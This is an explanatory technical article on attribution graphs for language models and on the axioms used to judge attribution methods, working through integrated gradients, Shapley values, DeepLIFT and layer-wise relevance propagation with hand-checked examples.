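# Attribution Axioms and Attribution Graphs: Completeness, Sensitivity, Implementation Invariance and the Choice of Baseline

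## What an attribution graph is and what its edges measure

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes are pieces of the prompt, learned units inside the model called features, and candidate next words. Each edge has a number that measures how much one node contributed directly to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced this form of the graph at Anthropic, extending a method of Dunefsky and colleagues. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) then applied it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. For example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, edges run from features for Dallas to features for Texas. The features for Texas and those for "capital" both have edges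 to features that promote the word "Austin".

The number on an edge is an attribution, a share of the credit for some result. Attribution methods for neural networks are older than these graphs, and since 2017 researchers have judged them by axioms, which are formal requirements such as the shares adding up to the result. Whether the edges of an attribution graph meet these requirements depends on what an edge measures, and understanding that measurement requires some knowledge of the transformer, the architecture behind these language models.

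### The parts of a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, word fragments, special characters) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token, and every layer adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), which traces features in image models, bases its attribution formula on this additivity, which lets a dot product measure what an earlier feature contributes to a later one. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with one "unembedding" vector per vocabulary item to produce scores called logits. The highest logit marks the most likely next token.

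Two kinds of layer add to the stream. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single token position. An MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number (a neuron) through a nonlinear function, and adds a weighted combination of the neurons' outputs back into the stream. The nonlinear function makes the effect of one part of the input depend on which other parts are present, which is the main obstacle to assigning credit.

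Attention layers move information between token positions, using several attention heads per layer. Each head first computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much the current position takes from itself and from each earlier position. It then applies a fixed matrix, the OV matrix, to the stream at those positions and takes the weighted sum of the results. Computing the pattern is nonlinear, but once the pattern is fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the stream it reads. The model also normalizes the stream before each layer reads it, dividing it by a measure of its size, which is another nonlinear step.

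### Features and transcoders

Individual neurons make poor units of explanation because most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions that stand for different concepts then have to overlap. Researchers therefore look for a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature, in this sense, is a learned, sparsely active unit that reads one direction of the model's internal state and writes along others. People label features by looking at the text that activates them most, and the labels are rough.

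A transcoder is a sparse network that supplies such features. Its training target is the output of an MLP layer, given that layer's input. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for building these graphs, give the two formulas:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input, z the feature activations and ĥ the reconstructed output. Each feature has a row of W_enc, its encoder vector, and a column of W_dec, its decoder vector. The quantity inside the brackets is the feature's pre-activation, the input sum before the function f applies a threshold. The common choice of f, JumpReLU, leaves a pre-activation above the threshold unchanged and sets anything below it to zero. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and feature activity. The better-known sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activations it receives,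 so it describes a state of the model. A transcoder instead approximates the MLP's computation, and its features connect the MLP's input to its output across the nonlinearity.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The transcoder therefore reconstructs each MLP output by summing the contributions of all features at that layer or below, with a separate decoder vector for each layer a feature writes to. This avoids long chains of near-identical features in the graph that only pass a concept from one layer to the next. They trained versions with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Attribution graphs can also be built from ordinary per-layer transcoders, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) did for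 the open Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*.

### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's output gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model, which only loosely matches the original. With their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Later open implementations leave a similar gap. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report that cross-layer transcoders for two small open models explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance they should reproduce. Errors of that size compound from layer to layer.

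The attribution graph therefore describes a corrected version, the local replacement model, which researchers build afresh for each prompt. They run the original model once on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs. They then replace each MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction plus an error term, defined as the true MLP output minus the reconstruction. If one coordinate of an MLP output is 2.0 and the transcoder gives 1.7, the error term adds a constant 0.3. They also hold the attention patterns and denominators fixed at their recorded values, which removes the remaining nonlinear steps between features but has its own drawbacks.

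This model matches the original's activations and logits exactly on its own prompt. There is no reason to expect a match on any other prompt, because the error terms and attention patterns come from the original one, which is why the model is called "local". *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same method to FLUX.1, an image generator, and explains how to handle its normalization, which subtracts a mean and then divides by a denominator. Subtracting a mean is linear, so the mean can still vary with the input and only the denominator needs to be held constant.

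Exact agreement at one point is a weak guarantee. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near a chosen point but can diverge from it farther away. Two models can produce identical numbers on a prompt through different mechanisms, and the difference shows only when someone perturbs a feature and measures the effect.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

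- Token embeddings, one for each token of the prompt. They have outgoing edges only.
- Active features, one node for each feature and token position at which the feature is above its threshold. They have edges in both directions.
- Error nodes, which hold the part of an MLP output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct. They have outgoing edges but none coming in, so the graph offers no account of where an error came from.
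- Output logits, for the likeliest next tokens. They have incoming edges only.

For a source feature s and a target t, Ameisen and colleagues define the weight of the edge as

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt. The factor w(s→t) is the derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to the source's activation, taken with all nonlinear parts frozen. It gives the amount by which the target's input sum would rise for each extra unit of activation in the source, if nothing else in between reacted.

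Written out, w adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector:

w(s→t) = Σ dec_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · enc_t

The sum runs over the layers ℓ that the source writes to before the target reads, from the source's layer to the one just below the target's. With per-layer transcoders the sum has one term, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes as the product of the source's decoder, the frozen transformer's Jacobian and the target's encoder. The Jacobian J contains the derivatives of the residual stream at the target's layer and token position with respect to the stream at the source's. J is a sum over paths. At each layer a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and by the attention weight between the two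 positions. The residual part of w is the same on every prompt, but the attention part changes with the attention pattern, so the same two features can have different weights between them in different graphs.

No path in this sum runs through an MLP or another feature. An edge therefore measures a direct effect, and an effect that passes through a third feature appears in the graph as two consecutive edges. Hanna and Ameisen describe how to compute all the edges into one target at once. They place the target's encoder vector as a gradient at the point where the target reads the residual stream, run the network's ordinary backward pass with attention patterns, normalization denominators and feature activations detached, and take the dot product of the gradient at each source with the vector that source writes. A feature writes its decoder vector times its activation, while an embedding or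 error node writes its own vector, with no separate activation factor. For a logit, the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector replaces the encoder vector, so edges into a logit measure direct effects on that token's logit relative to the average logit across the vocabulary.

Using the pre-activation as the target matters because the threshold is the only nonlinear step left in the local replacement model. The pre-activation is a linear function of everything before it, so its incoming edges split it into additive parts. For an active JumpReLU feature, the activation equals the pre-activation, so the same split applies to both.

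### The attribution problem

An attribution problem starts with a function of several variables, an actual input, and a baseline to compare that input with. An attribution method gives each variable a credit, and the credits are supposed to account for the difference between the function's value at the input and its value at the baseline.

A heating bill shows why attribution can be hard. Last month a household used 100 units at a price of 1.00 and paid 100. This month it used 120 units at 1.20 and paid 144. Higher use alone would have added 20, and the higher price alone another 20. The remaining 4 comes from both rising together, and attribution methods differ in how they assign it. Comparing the bill with the same month a year ago, instead of last month, would also credit use and price differently.

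An edge in an attribution graph is one entry in such a list. The function is the target's pre-activation in the local replacement model, the variables are the source features' activations together with the embeddings and error terms, and the actual input is their values on the prompt. Since the function is linear, it leaves no disputed amount like the 4 on the heating bill. The baseline is implicitly zero, because the edge formula multiplies w by the whole activation a_s rather than by a change in a_s.

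### A target with four sources

A toy case small enough to check by hand contains most of what is at issue. Let T be a feature with the pre-activation

h = 0.5a_A + 2a_B − 3a_C + e − 1

where A, B and C are earlier features and e is the contribution of an error node. On the prompt in question the values are as follows.

| Source | Value on the prompt | Weight w | Edge into T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
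| Feature B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Feature C | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Error node | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The pre-activation is 2 + 2 − 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 3.5. Suppose T's threshold is below this, so T is active with the value 3.5.

A and B receive the same credit, but A is strongly active with a weak connection to T, while B is weakly active with a strong one. If A is at the same token as T, 0.3 of its 0.5 could come through the residual stream and 0.2 through attention heads, and the graph would record only the sum. C has the largest weight but the smallest edge because it is inactive on this prompt. If C were active at 1, h would drop to 0.5. A real graph would leave C out because it contains only active features.

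The four edges add up to 4.5, one more than h, because h also includes a constant of −1 that belongs to no source. The formulas of Ameisen and colleagues have no such constant, so a pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. The transcoders that Hanna and colleagues describe do include constants, the bias terms b_enc and b_dec above, and the −1 can come from either.

T is also only one node in a graph that can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Its activation of 3.5 feeds further features and eventually a logit. The graph as a whole stands in for a model whose attention patterns and denominators do change when the input changes. We therefore have to ask separately whether each axiom holds for one edge, for a path such as the one from A through T to a logit, for the whole graph, and for the original model.

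## The axioms and what they guarantee

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned to requirements that can be checked by proof because they could not think of an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from the faults of the model or the side effects of altering the data. One test alters the parts of the input that received the most credit and measures how far the output drops. But an image with randomized pixels may resemble nothing in the network's training data, and its score may fall for that reason alone. Another test measures how much credit lands inside a box that people have drawn around the object. If a network recognizes a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, this test wrongly counts credit for the leaf as an error.

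Most of these requirements come from economics, where the problem is to divide the cost of a shared project among its users when that cost depends on how much each of them demands. Aumann and Shapley published a solution in 1974. Sundararajan and colleagues replaced the demands with a network's inputs, the cost with the network's output, and zero demand with the baseline.

### Six axioms

Let F be the function to explain, x the actual input, x′ the baseline, and Aᵢ the credit a method assigns to variable i.

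- Completeness: Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′). The heating bill rose from 100 to 144, so the credits for use and price must add up to 44. Both 22 + 22 and 20 + 24 qualify.
- Sensitivity (a): if x and x′ differ only in variable i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ ≠ 0. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. With baseline 0 and input 2, x must get some credit, although the derivative at 2 is zero.
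- Sensitivity (b), or dummy: if F does not depend on variable i, then Aᵢ = 0. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁², the variable x₂ gets nothing.
- Implementation invariance: if F(z) = G(z) for every z, then A(F) = A(G). A network that doubles its input and a network that adds two copies of it must give that input the same credit.
- Linearity: A(aF + bG) = aA(F) + bA(G). If a score is the average of two networks' outputs, its credits are the averages of their credits.
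- Symmetry preservation: if swapping variables i and j never changes F, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ = Aⱼ. For F = x₁x₂ with both inputs at 1 and both baselines at 0, x₁ and x₂ get equal credit.

Cost-sharing theory does not need implementation invariance as a separate axiom, because its methods work on the cost function itself. Some methods for neural networks use the network's internal steps, so the axiom restricts them.

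Completeness implies sensitivity (a), provided that variables equal to their baseline values get no credit. If only one variable differs from its baseline and the output changes, the credits must add up to that nonzero change, so the changed variable gets all of it. Sundararajan and colleagues left out the condition, and Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that the implication fails without it. For example, if F = x₁ + x₂, the baseline is (0, 5) and the input is (1, 5), a method that gives x₁ a credit of 0 and x₂ a credit of 1 is complete, yet it gives no credit to the only variable that changed. Integrated gradients (IG) meets the condition because each credit has a factor of xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero when the variable is unchanged.

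### Path methods and the uniqueness argument

A path method moves from the baseline to the input in tiny steps. At each step it credits every variable with the derivative of F with respect to that variable, times the distance the variable has just moved. For a path γ(t) that runs from x′ at t = 0 to x at t = 1, the total is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

The choice of path decides who gets credit for joint effects. On the heating bill, a path that raises use first and price second gives use 20 × 1.00 = 20 and price 0.20 × 120 = 24. The reverse order gives use 24 and price 20. Along a straight line both rise together, so the average price on the way is 1.10 and the average use is 110, and each variable gets 22. The straight line turns the general formula into integrated gradients:

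IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in three steps that the axioms lead to this formula:

1. Every path method satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. The credits at each step add up to the change in F, a variable that F ignores has a derivative of zero, integrals of sums are sums of integrals, and derivatives depend only on the function.
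2. Only path methods satisfy all four. For this they relied on a theorem that Friedman had proved for cost sharing in 2004.
3. Among path methods, only the straight line preserves symmetry. If a path lets x₁ lag behind x₂ for a stretch, one can construct a symmetric function that changes only there, as a product of one term in x₁ and the same term in x₂. The lagging variable then gets more credit, because it moves while the other term is already large.

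### What was wrong with the argument

Friedman's theorem does not apply directly to neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues note that it covers smooth cost functions that never fall when a demand rises, and allows only non-negative shares. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so its credits must sometimes be negative. Once negative credits are allowed, paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms.

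A path that doubles back can give a variable negative credit even if raising that variable never lowers the function. For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), one such path first loops around the unit square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). On this path x₁ falls once while x₂ is 1, which gives x₁ a credit of −1, and x₂ rises twice while x₁ is 1, which gives x₂ a credit of 2. The credits add up to 1, the change in F, but x₁ has negative credit although raising it never lowers F anywhere on the square.

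To exclude such methods, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no credit may be negative if F never falls as any variable moves from its baseline towards its input value. They then prove a corrected theorem for smooth functions: a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average over monotone paths, meaning paths on which no variable turns back. They extend the result to networks with ReLU and max functions, provided that the paths do not run along the kinks of F.

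The result is an average over paths, which need not reduce to a single path. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum had already stated the theorem in this form in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), and noted that an average can preserve symmetry without being IG. Symmetry can therefore single out IG only among methods that use one path.

Even that uniqueness claim is too strong. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, observed that the symmetry axiom applies only when two variables have the same baseline value and the same input value. They constructed a method that follows the straight line in those cases and a curve in others. This method satisfies the axiom but differs from IG, so IG is not unique. They call the example artificial and see no reason to prefer it.

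Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the proof of completeness for integrated gradients (IG), which assumed only that the function F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. The function max(x₁, x₂) meets that condition, but the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along its kink, where the partial derivatives do not exist, so IG is undefined there. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, as long as F is differentiable at almost every point of the path.

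*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaces the original claim with four sets of conditions, each of which does uniquely identify IG.

| Conditions | What the less familiar condition requires |
|---|---|
| A single monotone path, symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Converting an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves all credits unchanged |
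| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | With a zero baseline, if F depends only on the sum of the inputs, credits are proportional to the inputs |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | If F is nowhere steeper in one variable than G is in another, F's variable gets no more credit per unit of change than G's |
| A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation | With a zero baseline, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and x₂ a share of 1/101 |

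The symmetric monotonicity result and the rule for powers both apply to smooth functions. For networks with ReLU units, the symmetric monotonicity result requires either an adapted version of the axiom or non-decreasing positivity along with the original axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider it unlikely that a single best method exists, and they use the less common axioms as a guide to when IG is suitable. Proportionality, for example, makes sense for investors in a common fund, but it is less clear why it should apply to the inputs of a neural network.

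### Two complete answers that disagree

The main alternative to IG is the Shapley value, which also comes from cost sharing. It is computed by switching the variables from baseline to input one at a time, recording how much F changes at each switch, and averaging each variable's changes over all possible orders. Each order corresponds to a monotone path along the edges of a box, so the Shapley value is one of the averages that the corrected theorem allows, and it satisfies all six axioms.

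In the heating bill example, it agrees with IG, since the average of 20 and 24 is 22. Sundararajan and colleagues give a case where the two methods differ. Let F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), so that F rises from 0 to 1. The straight line from baseline to input consists of the points (t, 3t), so x₁ is smaller than x₂ everywhere after the start. The derivative of F along this line is therefore 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, and IG gives x₁ a credit of 1 and x₂ a credit of 0.

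The Shapley value averages each input's credit over the two orders in which x₁ and x₂ can switch. If x₁ switches first, F stays at min(1, 0) = 0 and rises only when x₂ switches, so x₂ gets all the credit. If x₂ switches first, F stays at min(0, 3) = 0 and x₁ gets all the credit. Each input therefore gets 1/2.

Both answers add up to 1, and both are reasonable. In a factory where x₁ counts car bodies and x₂ counts engines, bodies are the bottleneck if both supplies grow in proportion, but no car can leave without an engine. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. Their practical objections to the Shapley value are that it takes too many runs of the network and that an input with only some features switched may be unlike anything in the training data.

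The disagreement arises only when F is nonlinear. If F = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + c, linearity splits F into functions of one variable each, dummy gives the credit for each function to its own variable, and completeness fixes that credit at wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), leaving only the baseline to choose. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) generalizes this to smooth functions with inputs between 0 and 1. Any method with these three properties gives each variable the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder. If a small change in F also changes the credit at most proportionally, the remainder is at most LdM/2, where d is the number of variables, M is the greatest curvature of F, and L measures how strongly the method responds to changes in F.

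They take this as a sign that completeness and dummy are too restrictive, and build an alternative framework that keeps only linearity. The bound gives that conclusion limited support. It is tight for nearly linear functions but permits large differences for sharply curved functions of many variables. Even when the kink in min(x₁, x₂) is rounded off very slightly to make the function smooth, IG and the Shapley value disagree almost as much as before.

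A method can also satisfy an axiom for one function and violate it for another that seems to describe the same model. Janzing and colleagues take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both variables are 0 or 1 and are always equal in the data. One way to compute Shapley values replaces a missing variable with its expected value given the variables that are present. When x₂ = 1 is known, the expected value of f is 1 instead of 1/2, because x₁ must also be 1. For the input (1, 1), x₂ then gets a credit of 1/4, although f ignores it. This violates the dummy axiom for f, but satisfies it for the table of expected values, which depends on x₂. Replacing missing variables with draws from their overall distribution removes the problem in this example.

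### What credits reveal about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness and linearity do not justify the common reading of a positive credit as a sign that raising the variable would raise the output. For example, let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Let f(x) = x, and let g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives x a credit of 1 in both cases. But g is falling at the input, so raising x slightly would lower its output.

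The theorem concerns a user who sees only the credits and wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves when one variable moves by up to δ from its actual value. "Complete" has its usual meaning, but the baseline may be a distribution of inputs, in which case the credits add up to F(x) minus the average output over that distribution. "Linear" has a narrower meaning than in the list above. It requires only that, when the model is a sum of single-variable functions, each variable's credit equals the credit it would get from its own function alone. Methods that satisfy completeness, dummy and linearity as defined in the list meet this requirement.

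The baseline must also have some weight more than δ away from the actual value, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour with functions made of two linear pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. Under these conditions, any credit is compatible with any local behaviour. Whatever rule the user applies to the credits, its worst-case rate of correct detections cannot exceed its worst-case rate of false alarms, so by that standard it does no better than flipping a coin.

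This is a worst-case result about all models in a class, so credits could be more reliable for a trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the functions axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that, with a suitable baseline, the sign of the credit disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 in between 25% and 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether credits could predict the effect of raising a feature or identify features with a strong local effect. IG and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

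The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slopes are the same everywhere. This matters for attribution graphs, where a feature's pre-activation is a linear function of its sources in the local replacement model. The theorem also does not apply to the gradient for very small changes, because the gradient measures the local slope directly and does not depend on a distant baseline.

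### The case for axioms

The impossibility result limits what a user can infer from the credits assigned by a complete and linear method such as IG. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, wrongly describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but their defence of axioms does not depend on this description. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, the question of which explanation is correct usually has no answer, because the methods rest on different assumptions. Axioms make those assumptions explicit and, once proved for a method, do not have to be tested again on each dataset.

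Their example is F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), IG gives each variable 1/2. With baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, since only x₂ differs from the baseline. Both results satisfy every axiom, but each divides up the change in F from a different baseline. A reader who knows the baseline and the path can tell what a credit measures.

This is a good reason to state axioms, but it does not help a user who wants to know how changing a variable would affect the output. For that, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input.

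## How four attribution methods fare against the axioms

Gradient times input and integrated gradients (IG) use only derivatives of the function that the whole network computes. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead go backward through the network, dividing each unit's credit among the units that feed it. Most of the differences in which axioms the four methods satisfy follow from this distinction.

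All four methods can be worked by hand on the earlier example for sensitivity (a), F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). As a network, F has one hidden unit with pre-activation z = 1 − x and activation a = ReLU(z), and it outputs 1 − a. At the baseline x = 0, the unit is on, with z = a = 1, and the output is 0. At the input x = 2, the unit is off, with z = −1 and a = 0, and the output is 1. A complete method must therefore give x a credit of 1.

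### Gradient times input

Aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x)

Gradient × input takes one forward pass, one backward pass and one multiplication per variable. F is flat at x = 2, so x receives an attribution of 2 × 0 = 0, which violates sensitivity (a) and completeness. The method satisfies sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and symmetry preservation, because the derivatives at a point depend only on the function.

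The formula has an implicit baseline of zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a linear (first-order Taylor) estimate of the effect of replacing the input with zero. The estimate uses the slope at the input for the whole distance to zero, so it is correct only if the slope stays the same along the way.

Thresholds cause a related fault. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output and the credit are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is 0.01, but x gets a credit of 10.01 and the constant −10 accounts for the difference. Increasing x by 0.02 thus raises its credit by about 10. With a baseline of 0, IG and DeepLIFT both give x a credit of 0.01 at x = 10.01.

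### Integrated gradients

To compute IG, a program takes the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the straight line from baseline to input, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average for each feature i by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. Completeness requires the credits to add up to F(x) − F(x′), so if they don't, the program should use more points.

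In the example, the slope of F is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and 0 between x = 1 and x = 2. The average slope is 1/2, so x gets an attribution of 2 × 1/2 = 1. IG satisfies all six axioms wherever the integral exists and completeness can be proved, but the user has to choose the baseline and run many backward passes.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT gets by with one backward pass. The user chooses a reference input, runs the network on it, and records the activation of every unit. After a second run on the actual input, each unit has a difference from its reference value, written Δ. The method then gives every connection a multiplier, which is the credit passed along it per unit of difference:

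- Linear rule: if z = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the multiplier from xᵢ to z is wᵢ. The bias b is the same in both runs and cancels, so biases never get credit.
- Rescale rule: if a = σ(z) for some nonlinear function σ, the multiplier from z to a is Δa/Δz. When Δz is close to zero, the derivative of σ takes its place.

The backward pass multiplies the multipliers along each path from an input xᵢ to the output and adds up the products. The credit of xᵢ is this sum times Δxᵢ. Shrikumar and colleagues show that these credits add up to the change in the output. They call this property summation-to-delta, and it is the same as completeness.

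In the example, z moves from 1 to −1 and a moves from 1 to 0, so the Rescale multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 1/2. The weights before and after the hidden unit are both −1, so the total multiplier is also 1/2. Since Δx = 2, x gets a credit of 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues use a similar network with two inputs to show why a reference helps. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at the input (1, 1), both derivatives are zero, and setting either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1. Gradients and one-at-a-time removal therefore give neither input any credit, while DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives each 1/2.

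The Rescale rule can also give no credit to an input that matters. For min(x₁, x₂) with a zero reference, it gives all the credit to the smaller input, as IG did for the input (1, 3). A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions to a unit separately. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that RevealCancel averages the effect of adding the positive part before the negative part and after it. If a network computes the minimum as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the positive part of the ReLU's input at (1, 3) is 1 and the negative part is −3. The positive part raises the ReLU's output by 1 if added first and by 0 if added second, an average of 1/2. The negative part lowers it by 1/2 on average. Each input then gets 1/2, which is also its Shapley value.

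DeepLIFT loses completeness when a network multiplies two computed quantities. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At the input (3, 2), both factors are 2 and the output is 4, while at the zero baseline the output is 0. The Rescale rule covers the two ReLU units but not the product, so Ancona and colleagues use the product's ordinary derivative, which with respect to each factor equals the other factor. Each input then gets a credit of 4, so the credits sum to 8 instead of 4. IG gives x₁ a credit of 8/3 and x₂ a credit of 4/3, which sum to 4.

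The 2016 version of DeepLIFT avoided this with a rule for products that divided the joint effect of two factors equally between them, so each input would get 2 here. Products matter for transformers because their attention heads multiply attention weights by vectors that also depend on the input.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define LRP by a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy. Every unit has a score called relevance. The output unit's relevance is the output itself, and each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed it. The conservation property requires total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer.

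A method can satisfy conservation and still explain an output poorly. For F = x₁ − x₂ and the input (3, 1), the output is 2. Dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term gives x₁ a credit of 1.5 and x₂ a credit of 0.5. These credits sum to the output, but x₂ gets positive credit even though it lowers the output.

The basic rule keeps the signs. If unit i has activation aᵢ and connects to unit j with weight wᵢⱼ, it receives from j the relevance

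Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ

For x₁ − x₂ this gives 3 and −1. The denominator contains only the contributions of other units, so the rule assigns nothing to any bias of unit j and distributes the bias's share among the inputs. At x = 2, the function x + 1 equals 3 and the basic rule attributes all 3 to x, whereas completeness with a zero baseline requires 2. The basic rule therefore conserves the output F(x), which equals the change from the baseline only if F is zero at the baseline.

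The rule also fails if the denominator is zero, and it produces very large scores if the denominator is nearly zero. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to prevent this. In the form that Ancona and colleagues analyse, the denominator also includes the bias:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

Here zⱼ is the full pre-activation, and the bias receives a share of the relevance as if it were another input. For x + 1 at x = 2, x gets 2 and the bias gets 1, apart from the small amount that ε removes.

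For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the epsilon rule starts with a relevance of 1 at the output. The output is the sum of a bias of 1 and a contribution of −1 × 0 from the hidden unit, so the bias receives all the relevance and the hidden unit receives none. The input x therefore also receives 0, as it does under gradient times input. Under the basic rule, the result is 0/0.

### The reference implied by LRP

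This result conflicts with Sundararajan and colleagues' statement that DeepLIFT and LRP deal with sensitivity by using a baseline. The statement is accurate for DeepLIFT, but Bach and colleagues say explicitly that LRP needs no second point besides the input. Their paper also presents a different procedure, a Taylor-type decomposition, which does use a second point, a nearby one where the classifier's output is zero.

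LRP implicitly uses a reference of zero at each unit separately. Ancona and colleagues prove that its epsilon rule, with negligible ε, is equivalent to an ordinary backward pass in which the ratio σ(z)/z replaces the derivative of each nonlinear function, followed by multiplication by the input. This ratio can be written (σ(z) − 0)/(z − 0), which is the change in the unit's activation divided by the change in its pre-activation, both measured from zero. DeepLIFT's ratio has the same form, but it subtracts the values obtained by running the network on the reference input.

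The two references differ in the example. At x = 0 the hidden unit's pre-activation is 1, because of its bias. DeepLIFT therefore measures a fall in the unit's activation from 1 to 0 and passes credit for it back to x. LRP compares the activation of 0 with an assumed reference of 0, so there is no change and it passes nothing back. No input produces the state that LRP assumes, since x = 0 and z = 0 cannot both hold.

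In networks without biases whose nonlinear functions map zero to zero, an all-zero input makes every unit zero. LRP then has the same reference as DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, and the description by Sundararajan and colleagues is correct. A tanh unit at z = 10 shows the benefit. Its derivative is almost zero, so gradient times input gives the input almost no credit. LRP uses σ(z)/z in place of the derivative, and tanh(10)/10 is about 0.1, so LRP gives the input a credit of about 1. For an active or inactive ReLU, however, σ(z)/z equals the derivative, 1 or 0, so LRP has no such advantage over the gradient.

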